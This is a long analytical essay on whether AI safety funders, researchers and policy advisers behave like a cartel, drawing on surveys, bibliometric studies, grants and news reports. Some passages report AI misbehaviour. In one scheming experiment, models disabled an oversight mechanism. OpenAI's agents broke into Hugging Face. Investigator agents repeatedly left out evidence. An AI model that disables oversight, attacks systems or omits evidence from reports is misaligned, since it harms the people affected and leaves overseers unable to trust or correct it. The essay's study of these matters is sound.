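In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed the leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were about to attend. Of these, 59 let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people chose 70% or more.

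Nobody in this group thought the danger negligible, but 5% and 95% are very different estimates. Someone at 5% thinks humanity will probably be fine and may regard safety work as insurance, while someone at 95% should welcome almost any delay, whatever its drawbacks.

Some of the spread may only reflect how people understood the question, since two people who expect the same future could interpret it differently and give very different numbers. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

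The respondents agreed much more about when AGI would arrive. Their median year for an even chance of AGI was 2033, and half of them chose a year between 2031 and 2036. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25<sup>2</sup>).

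An older survey gives some idea of how unusual these dates are. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues said when they expected machines to be able to do all human tasks or occupations. The middle half of their median dates ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, a range of more than 75 years, compared with five years at the summit. Automating everything is harder than automating 90% of jobs, the milestone used at the summit, and rapid progress since 2023 may have brought many of the surveyed researchers' forecasts forward. Still, the gap is large enough that differences in who answered probably explain much of it.

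Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety movement, says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that around a fifth of the people on Time magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. A reader who knows little about AI might mistake the AI safety group's views for the consensus of the whole field.

### Who was in the room

Readers of the summit's results soon objected to the sample. One commenter wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, told them to read memos by some of the best-connected invitees, polled them, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

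An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter suggested. Many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. The organisers recommended some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did poorly.

Another commenter listed five groups whose views the survey might have missed or blurred together:

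- MIRI and those who share its pessimism;
- Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems;
- academic machine-learning researchers;
- people who study risks from politics and from many AI systems interacting;
- Anthropic's circle, which is more comfortable with racing to build advanced AI.

An attendee thought two or three of the five groups were decently represented at the summit. The commenter proposed a stricter test, whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from each group, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. If so, the survey probably understates how much AI safety researchers disagree.

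The answers also aren't 59 independent opinions, because these people read each other's work and often know each other. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to reduce this problem by asking safety researchers to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others. This was sensible, but people may not know which of their opinions they picked up from friends.

### The comparison with climate scientists

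People who study a danger usually believe in it, so the funded researchers' shared belief in AI risk is not proof of a plot. Most climate scientists think that humans are warming the planet, and few people would regard their agreement as evidence of a cartel. This argument is less convincing as a reason to trust the researchers' belief.

Many people enter AI safety because they are already worried about AI, whereas a student can take up atmospheric physics without any opinion about global warming and then learn about it from temperature records that anyone can check. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written by someone sympathetic to the cause, warns that the organizers of clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023 had an incentive to focus on recruiting people and worry less about whether the arguments were solid. Many of the recruiters weren't experts in AI safety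 or machine learning.

Self-selection of this kind can produce a field of mostly worried people before any funder gets involved. Suppose 1,000 people know enough about AI to judge the risk, and 100 of them put it at 25% or more. If half of those 100 go into AI safety, but only one in 20 of the other 900 do, the field will have 50 members with high estimates and 45 with lower ones. About 53% of the field would then put the risk at 25% or more, compared with 10% of the original 1,000.

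But AI researchers outside the safety field aren't a neutral comparison group either. People who expect their work building AI to end in disaster might well leave, so those who stay may be more optimistic. The climate comparison is stronger for claims about what current models can do, which outsiders can measure, than for claims about the chance of extinction.

The amount of agreement also depends on who counts as being in the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on this, but they find a tendency to describe the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. If people must accept that goal to count as safety researchers, their agreement on it follows from the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, such as work on bias and privacy. The field would then include many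 people who doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival.

### Who works with whom

The best-known study of the field's culture is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and several colleagues. They examined four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into a single epistemic community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company, and read safety papers on the community's forum.

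The study explains how a newcomer could absorb a whole outlook without anyone imposing it. It is less useful for measuring agreement, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Reading groups, career advice and prizes are common in other fields too, so without a comparison it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually close-knit.

Some of Ahmed's own observations suggest that the funded researchers don't all share the same beliefs. In 2024 she told Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors who took money from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund regarded it as just another grant. She had also met people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Ahmed worries that such professors never asked what the money was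 meant to promote. But if they didn't know, the fund can't have been supporting only people who shared its views.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by whether they used terms typical of safety, of ethics or of both. Then they mapped who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper. About 83% of the collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

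Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers 74% of the time, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers 68% of the time. Only 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the same people had been labeled at random.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two sides. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration seems to come from a few people writing papers with many others, rather than from a split between the fields. Also, 51% of the authors on the map had used terms from both fields, so a strict division into two camps describes only about half of them.

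Co-authorship is an imperfect guide to whether researchers think alike. Two safety researchers may write a paper together but disagree about nearly everything outside it, and an ethicist and a safety researcher who have never met might agree about regulation.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to rate 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, and found that 95.4% didn't seriously engage with the other field. This doesn't necessarily show mutual contempt, since a paper about a technical flaw in a model may have no reason to discuss ethics. 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field, compared with 75% of ethics papers. Attacks on the other field were rare, but more common in ethics papers (1.5%) than in safety papers (0.3%). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also call it an oversimplification that safety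 researchers are all committed to strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most.

### What they study and who checks it

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used AI models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Three topics made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and training models to behave as intended.

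That is fairly narrow, but the ethics papers weren't much more varied. By Silva's figures, their three largest topics (privacy, fair allocation and social bias) made up 60% of the total. Silva mainly objects to what the safety papers leave out. Only 11% of their abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract named Black communities.

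The papers also rarely dealt with catastrophe. Only 28 were about scheming, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or AI control, and 97% of all the safety papers appeared at ordinary machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The papers show little sign that a shared doctrine about extinction governs the field.

But conference papers are a poor sample of what the donors pay for, because much of the work by groups like Redwood Research appears elsewhere. Silva found only two papers on AI control, Redwood's speciality, though Redwood received one of Coefficient Giving's largest grants.

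Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, yet its late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is quite critical. The article describes AI safety as a separate system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without dealing with universities. The main reason for this separation is speed, since even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper and people who expect AGI within a few years don't want to wait.

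Some of the reasons these researchers think alike are less flattering. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at academic conferences. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." On the Alignment Forum, where many of them post, new members must first win the trust of existing ones, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough to get in.

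An unconventional system can still do good science, but someone has to check the results. Navaie read ten alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, though nine seriously discussed their limitations. The sample was small and coded by one person, and the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Navaie plans a larger study with a second coder.

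Funders may also have influenced which methods became popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blames it on Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. Transformer also reports that some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to this research rediscover existing methods because they don't follow mainstream work. Hendrycks's explanation would fit a selection effect, but professors had their own reasons to join in, since students wanted supervisors. The method's popularity also may not last, since Google DeepMind has cut back some of its work in this area.

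### Lessons from a chimp

The most pointed criticism of the field's methods came from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, who study the same dangers. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

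A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and supposedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers were thrilled, but many had raised the animals they studied almost as their own children, and they mostly wrote down impressive moments without asking how often these would happen by chance. Herb Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, recorded every session with his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. In his longest "sentence", Nim begged for an orange with 16 signs in no particular order. After Terrace published his results, funding for the research disappeared.

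Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and no clear account of what would count as scheming. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The models then learned that their developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism when they found they could. They may have been scheming, or just obeying an unusually emphatic instruction.

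Summerfield and colleagues think part of the problem is that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that already expects very powerful AI soon. They think these researchers may therefore read too much into what a model does. Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the danger, but they think the existing methods are too weak to support strong claims either way.

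This charge is more serious than saying the researchers all worry about AI, because a shared worry might distort their results. But AI researchers can correct such mistakes more easily than the ape researchers could, because anyone with access to a model can repeat an experiment with milder instructions, while hardly anyone else could test Washoe. The criticism also dates from July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers no longer have to rely entirely on staged scenarios, though the break-in alone can't show that the agents were hiding a goal.

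### Pausing or building

People who share the premise can still want opposite things. At the summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. The average answer leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI systems from seizing power themselves, which critics often treat as the group's central concern. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. The question was ambiguous, because some people may have assumed a fixed budget while others voted for more of everything. But only 15% named technical safety research as one of the three areas most in need of significantly more money, placing it tenth out of 14, far behind advocacy and policy.

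The deepest division is over whether to pause development or try to build advanced AI safely. According to Roytburg and Miller, Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and wipe out humanity. If that is right, a more careful company would still cause the same disaster. One summit respondent conceded that a pause would be very hard to achieve, but thought every plan for going ahead at full speed looked fragile too.

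People who favour building these systems reply that somebody will create them anyway, so it is better for cautious developers to get there first. Many researchers also think they need to work at a company to study the most advanced models. Transformer calls the first argument "safety-washing" when company leaders make it, because it lets them warn of catastrophe while they race ahead.

The two sides disagree about several things that evidence could help to settle. Some people at the summit thought that developers had largely fixed the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more powerful ones. Some thought that having AI systems do much of the alignment research themselves was a workable strategy, while others suspected that it amounted to "build a superintelligence and hope for the best". The two sides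 also disagree about whether competing companies and countries would keep to a pause.

The answers affect people's careers. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes the world safer may advise a talented graduate to work there, while someone who thinks it is speeding up a deadly race will advise against it. One summit respondent complained that most AI safety fellowships already serve as internship programmes for the AI companies. In November 2026 some safety researchers signed a public statement against Anthropic.

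Despite these disagreements, hardly anyone involved thinks the danger is too small to bother with. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe will naturally hire few people who think it won't happen, but could still pay a few well-informed sceptics to look for mistakes in the premise.

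## Coordination among funders, organisations and policy advisers

The third premise of the cartel charge is that donors, the groups they fund and the advisers those groups place in government coordinate their decisions. They could all agree that AI is dangerous and still decide separately. They certainly know each other, as they change jobs within a small circle, meet at private events and recommend the same charities. But having once shared an employer is a much weaker tie than a promise between two funders to refuse the same applicant.

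### Jobs, meetings and shared advice

The ties created by job changes are the easiest to find. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown and now runs the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank. Until the end of 2023 he also belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic, according to VentureBeat. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's early AI grantmaking, joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

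Job moves like these help explain how ideas and trust spread, but former colleagues often disagree. Holding two posts at once matters more. In autumn 2023 Matheny had a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone had agreed to coordinate, because he was running RAND, which was advising the White House on AI rules, while helping to oversee a company that would have to follow them.

AI safety grantmakers also have similar careers. The head of an advocacy group that needed their grants reviewed the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of those at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of the grantmakers seemed to have made grants at a traditional foundation. Typically, they had spent a couple of years on AI safety research, then worked for an effective altruist organisation, then become grantmakers. The advocate had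 a grievance, but sent the five funders a draft a week before publication, and none of their corrections changed the main finding.

People with such similar backgrounds may well turn down the same applicant without consulting each other. According to the same advocate, these funders also don't use written criteria to score most applications for work on AI policy. This makes collusion harder to rule out, because a group that Longview or Coefficient Giving turns down usually has no score to cite. Some American counties publish applicants' scores when they award money for homelessness services, so a group there can show that it scored well and still got no grant.

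The Meta Coordination Forum is an invitation-only meeting for leaders of effective altruist organisations. At least one participant has used it to argue for a wider range of work. MacAskill wrote *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* as a memo for the forum, and in it he wanted the movement to spread its people and money to neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk that somebody uses AI to stage a coup. He suggested that 15% of the movement's people, and later 30%, should work mainly outside its established causes. But he also wrote that much of the movement's analysis happens in person, on private Slack channels or in shared documents, so outsiders can't check what else its leaders discuss.

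Shared advice is a stronger tie because it directly affects which groups get funded. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group that Open Philanthropy helped to create. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* argues that Horizon could use more money without necessarily displacing other funders. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, probably the field's two largest funders in 2026, also exchange information. If advisers rely on each other's lists, a good group that they leave out could get no funding, as in an information cascade. But a recommendation doesn't commit anyone to refuse groups that aren't on the list.

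### Horizon's fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators leading work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. A fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries.

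The fellows came through Horizon, which trains people with technical knowledge part-time for about ten weeks, then supports them for a year or two in a government office or think tank. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows, when the programme was still named after Open Philanthropy. The programme advertised for applicants under its funder's name, which is hard to reconcile with Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert. Still, a voter who dealt with a Senate aide would have had no particular reason to know who paid the aide's salary.

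Critics inferred that the fellows were steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Lazzaro gives no example of a bill that a fellow changed.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in a Chronicle of Philanthropy interview, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme because he had never run a non-profit, but that he had run it independently. Horizon takes no policy positions, he said, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. The fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. One fellow helped run the government's free Covid test and mask programme, and others have worked on auditing AI tools for fairness, a typical AI ethics subject.

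Later reporting gives some support to both sides. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. But the Examiner describes a possible case of influence. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow while his office was drafting letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's business with China. He then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, a cause close to the export controls that many effective altruists support. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow did help, Banks might have wanted a fellow because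 he was already worried about China.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders. Zwetsloot's reply deals with instructions from donors, but donors can have influence without giving instructions. Open Philanthropy set up the original fellowship for AI and biosecurity policy. A Senate office could therefore use the programme to get a free expert on AI but not one on pensions, and that may affect what the office spends time on, whatever the expert believes. This is power over the agenda, but one funder exercised it alone, so it isn't evidence of an agreement between funders.

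### RAND, CSET and the executive order

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's 30 October executive order on AI. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about it. Citing Politico, Cruz said that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order included all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to Congress.

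A RAND spokesperson said that its staff had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In a comment in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson said that RAND's job is to research important subjects and share the results. But according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses "informed" both new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. RAND probably had considerable influence on the order.

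It is less clear that Open Philanthropy did. It gave RAND $16 million in two gifts. It left the first, of $5.5 million, to Matheny's discretion, and he put it into a training programme and a research fund. The second, listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, was $10.5 million on the same terms. It was awarded in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, so it came too late to pay for much of the drafting. Open Philanthropy later gave another $6 million. The support continued into 2025 with $2.5 million, partly for a new centre on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

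Open Philanthropy left the money to Matheny's discretion, so it didn't specify any conclusions. But a funder has little need to if it chooses somebody whose judgement it already admires. As with the heart drugs, selection may be enough to produce conclusions the funder favours.

Cruz overstated how close the ties were. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He also listed Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee more than eight months after Matheny had left. Matheny was a trustee while RAND was working on the order, and Cruz could have made that better point instead.

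Some RAND staff were openly unimpressed by effective altruism. Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor the opposing movement to advance AI as fast as possible was "particularly helpful" for policy. He invited anyone to try pushing an ideological agenda at RAND, saying "it is not set up to do that". One researcher can't speak for all of RAND, but he was free to disagree publicly with any party line it had.

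CSET connects these cases. Open Philanthropy was its main funder, Matheny founded it, and Zwetsloot helped launch it. Zwetsloot says he got the idea for Horizon at CSET because he kept meeting technically skilled people whom think tanks wouldn't risk hiring without policy experience. One funder therefore backed three organisations whose leaders had worked together, and all three advised the government on AI. This was a fairly successful strategy for influencing policy, but it does not amount to a cartel.

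### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

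Three months later the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, described the letter as part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) presents the letter as a call to slow down, which is more than the signatories jointly requested. Some of them did call for a slowdown in their own comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

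Wang's main evidence is below, with the kind of tie each item shows.

| Wang's evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support | An agreement to organise a letter |
| Two congressmen introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach | No tie to the letter, since one of them cited the breach as his reason |
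| Anthropic ranks first among one congressman's campaign contributors and second among the other's | Shared funding, but of politicians and not of the letter |
| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, joined the effective altruists' online forum in 2015 and spoke at their conference in 2016 | Acquaintance |
| Hedley was a director at Longview in 2024–25, and Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund | A past job, which he held after the Future Fund had closed |
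| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | Shared funding, but of a different organisation |
| Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute | Acquaintance at most |
| In April Adler gave to a political committee whose money comes mostly from a group that Anthropic funds | A shared political aim, three months before the breach |
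| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode AI | Shared funding |

Only the first item shows people acting together on the letter, and a letter signed by more than a thousand employees of rival companies requires some coordination. Wang has shown that it had organisers with friends in effective altruism. To show that donors were behind it, he would need evidence such as a grant for the letter or messages in which a funder and Guidelight planned it.

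The personal ties would probably have been there no matter who organised the statement. Forlini reports that many effective altruists have joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they worry about AI, so almost any group of safety-minded employees at those companies will include people with accounts on the movement's forum. The speed is slightly better evidence of preparation, since a week is a short time to write a statement and collect signatures. But campaigners often have a draft ready and wait for the news to make it relevant.

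Wang also counts Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as part of the campaign, as Goertzel had done in September. Goertzel says Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which suggests that Coxon meant what he said. He could still have planned the publicity carefully and had help from friends.

If the AI companies followed Gao's advice and agreed among themselves to slow down, they would look much more like an ordinary cartel than the donors do, because they would be sellers jointly restricting their output. That may be one reason to ask the government to impose a slowdown instead.

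### Is there anything funders have agreed not to fund?

So far the evidence shows shared staff, shared advice and some joint campaigning, but the second test requires an understanding between independent funders about what *not* to support. No such understanding has been found, and some of the funders' conduct is hard to reconcile with one. For example, Coefficient Giving has recommended projects to other donors after Good Ventures chose not to fund them.

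Critics have suggested two possible cases of coordination. Some campaigners say that effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns to pause AI because they might lose influence with the AI companies. If several funders made that calculation separately, the result would be parallel conduct rather than coordination, and Tallinn's support for strict limits on AI suggests that not all of them did. Others say that policy groups risk losing Open Philanthropy's money if they work with the political right. Horizon is a counterexample, because it has placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats. This complaint also concerns only one funder, so it is not evidence of coordination between funders.

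The lack of a known blacklist is only moderate evidence that none exists, because funders talk in private and rarely publish why they refuse funding.

### A good reason to coordinate

Funders could have a respectable motive for agreeing not to fund something. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members are well-meaning and careful, some will overestimate the action's value by chance. The member who overestimates it most is the most likely to act, so the group as a whole acts too often.

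Suppose five funders consider a project that would do $1 million more harm than good. Their honest estimates of its net value are −$3 million, −$2 million, −$2 million, −$1 million and +$3 million. The average, −$1 million, is correct, and four of the five would decline to fund the project, but the fifth thinks it is excellent and pays for it.

Lewars conceded this danger when he argued for more funders. A voting rule would reduce it. If each of the five has a 16% chance of mistaking such a project for a good one, and they judge independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one will fund it. If they agree to fund only projects that at least three of them approve, the chance that it gets funded falls to about 3%.

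Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position share information and treat everyone else's inaction as a reason to doubt their own enthusiasm. If that isn't enough, they should defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote. Giving every member a veto would create the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic member would then decide.

The argument applies best to harm that is hard to undo. A funder that pays for an unproductive workshop wastes only its own money, but funding research that helps people build dangerous AI puts everyone at risk. AI safety funders worry about funding such research by mistake, so they have an unusually good reason to talk to each other before making some grants.

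### How the remedy looks from outside

Suppose that a researcher has a good but unfashionable idea, and each of the five funders has only a 30% chance of seeing its value. If they decide separately, she has an 83% chance of getting at least one offer (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). Under the majority rule her chance is about 16%, so the rule would stop most unorthodox projects as well as most harmful ones.

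She might later learn that one funder had liked her proposal but turned it down because the others objected. That would be a strong plus factor, since the funder acted against its own judgement. She would be right that the funders had agreed not to fund her. She would be shut out whatever their motive, and they would struggle to prove that they had been worried about harm rather than her opinions.

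A rule would be easier to defend if funders published it, limited it to projects that might cause serious and lasting harm, and told applicants when they had used it. Such a rule would clearly not cover a blog post attacking Coefficient Giving. A political campaign that some funders expect to provoke a backlash against AI safety would be harder to judge. A funder who believes the cause is vital could easily come to see criticism of it as harmful.

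Voting also works less well if the voters make the same mistakes. The calculations assume that the five judge independently, but the census of grantmakers suggests they learned the job in much the same places. If all five overlook the same things, three votes may contain little more information than one.

AI safety funders don't appear to have adopted a formal rule of this kind. Informal deference is harder to detect but could have the same effect on an applicant.

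### Who checks the evaluators

Conflicts of interest can exist without any agreement, and the most serious ones in this network involve the groups that assess AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises, according to TNW. They estimated that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that their major findings emerged only after OpenAI had supplied more complete data. The investigators also used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the analysis, and these agents repeatedly left out evidence and made mistakes. However honest the investigators were, they depended on the company they were investigating for access to evidence.

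Redwood also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with Coefficient Giving, a donor whose wealth comes partly from a stake in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found in tax filings that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood relied on its savings until Coefficient Giving gave it a large grant in November 2025.

The same article describes closer ties at SaferAI, a non-profit that scores AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is an observer on the company's board. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on how it calculates the scores. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has lowered the company's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which suggests that it isn't trying to flatter Anthropic. SaferAI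 publishes its scoring method but no policy on conflicts of interest.

The article is unsigned and contains at least one bad mistake. It puts Coefficient Giving's total grants for all causes at $336 million, while TNW's figure is about $7 billion. Its facts about particular evaluators are easier to check. According to the article, METR has deliberately moved away from Coefficient Giving's money and now has donors such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. That counts against the claim that METR depends on Good Ventures. But METR still needs AI companies to let it test their unreleased models, and no law requires them to.

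Some companies have since made evaluators' access more formal. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

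These terms are an improvement on access by private favour, because readers can see what a company is allowed to cut. They reveal less about money, and a reader judging a report on Anthropic would also want to know how much of the evaluator's budget comes from people who own Anthropic shares, and whether any of the evaluator's staff own them too. Drug researchers routinely have to disclose such interests, but no regulator requires AI evaluators to do so. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks can't choose their examiners.

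## What happens to dissenters and outsiders

The fourth premise of the cartel charge is that dissenters and outsiders lose grants, jobs or access. This is hard to check because people who are afraid rarely give their names. In the available accounts, many people say they feared a penalty, far fewer can identify one, and some lost money because a donor disliked the people they associated with.

### *Democratising Risk*

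In the best-known case, two early-career researchers from inside the field argued in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) that existing ways of studying existential risk aren't yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm. One of their concerns was that people might take exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe, and that these measures have their own dangers.

Carla Zoe Cremer described what it took to publish the paper in a post on the effective altruists' forum. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and the pair had sought out about half of the reviewers as likely sceptics. She wrote that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Some reviewers told them that the community welcomed criticism and then tried to stop the paper's publication. Senior scholars said in private that people who criticised the movement's central figures could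 lose their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

Cremer added that she and Luke Kemp didn't know whether those fears were warranted. She reported no threats from funders and no grants that she or Kemp had lost. The pressure she described came from other researchers, who were guessing how funders would react. She didn't name them, so nobody can ask for their side. Her account is decent evidence that researchers feared funders, but weak evidence that funders punished critics. Such fear can still discourage criticism, even if the funder would never have punished anyone.

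The replies were friendlier than the reviews. MacAskill wrote that the story pained him, and he offered to help find money for in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Cremer said that many effective altruists had disagreed respectfully and improved the paper.

She also wanted structural changes, such as breaking up big funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and giving ordinary members some control over grants. She discussed these ideas on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), which later linked to a rebuttal called "The EA community does not own its donors' money". The rebuttal is a good reply to anyone who wants members to vote on how Moskovitz spends his fortune, but it doesn't apply to whistleblowers, because a movement can protect them without controlling a donor's money.

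### What "value-aligned" means

About ten people, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote the anonymous 2023 critique *Doing EA Better*. They argued that effective altruists who call someone "value-aligned" usually mean that the person accepts an orthodoxy as well as wanting to do as much good as possible. They said this orthodoxy includes utilitarianism, longtermism, the rationalists' style of reasoning and a faith in technocratic philanthropy. If employers and grantmakers select for that orthodoxy, they will turn away people who share the movement's goal but not its philosophy.

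The authors also distinguished "shallow" critiques, such as correcting an error in a cost-effectiveness estimate, from "deep" ones, such as asking whether a few billionaires should direct the field. They thought the movement rewarded shallow critiques and resisted deep ones, and that writing a deep critique would sharply reduce a person's chance of getting a grant.

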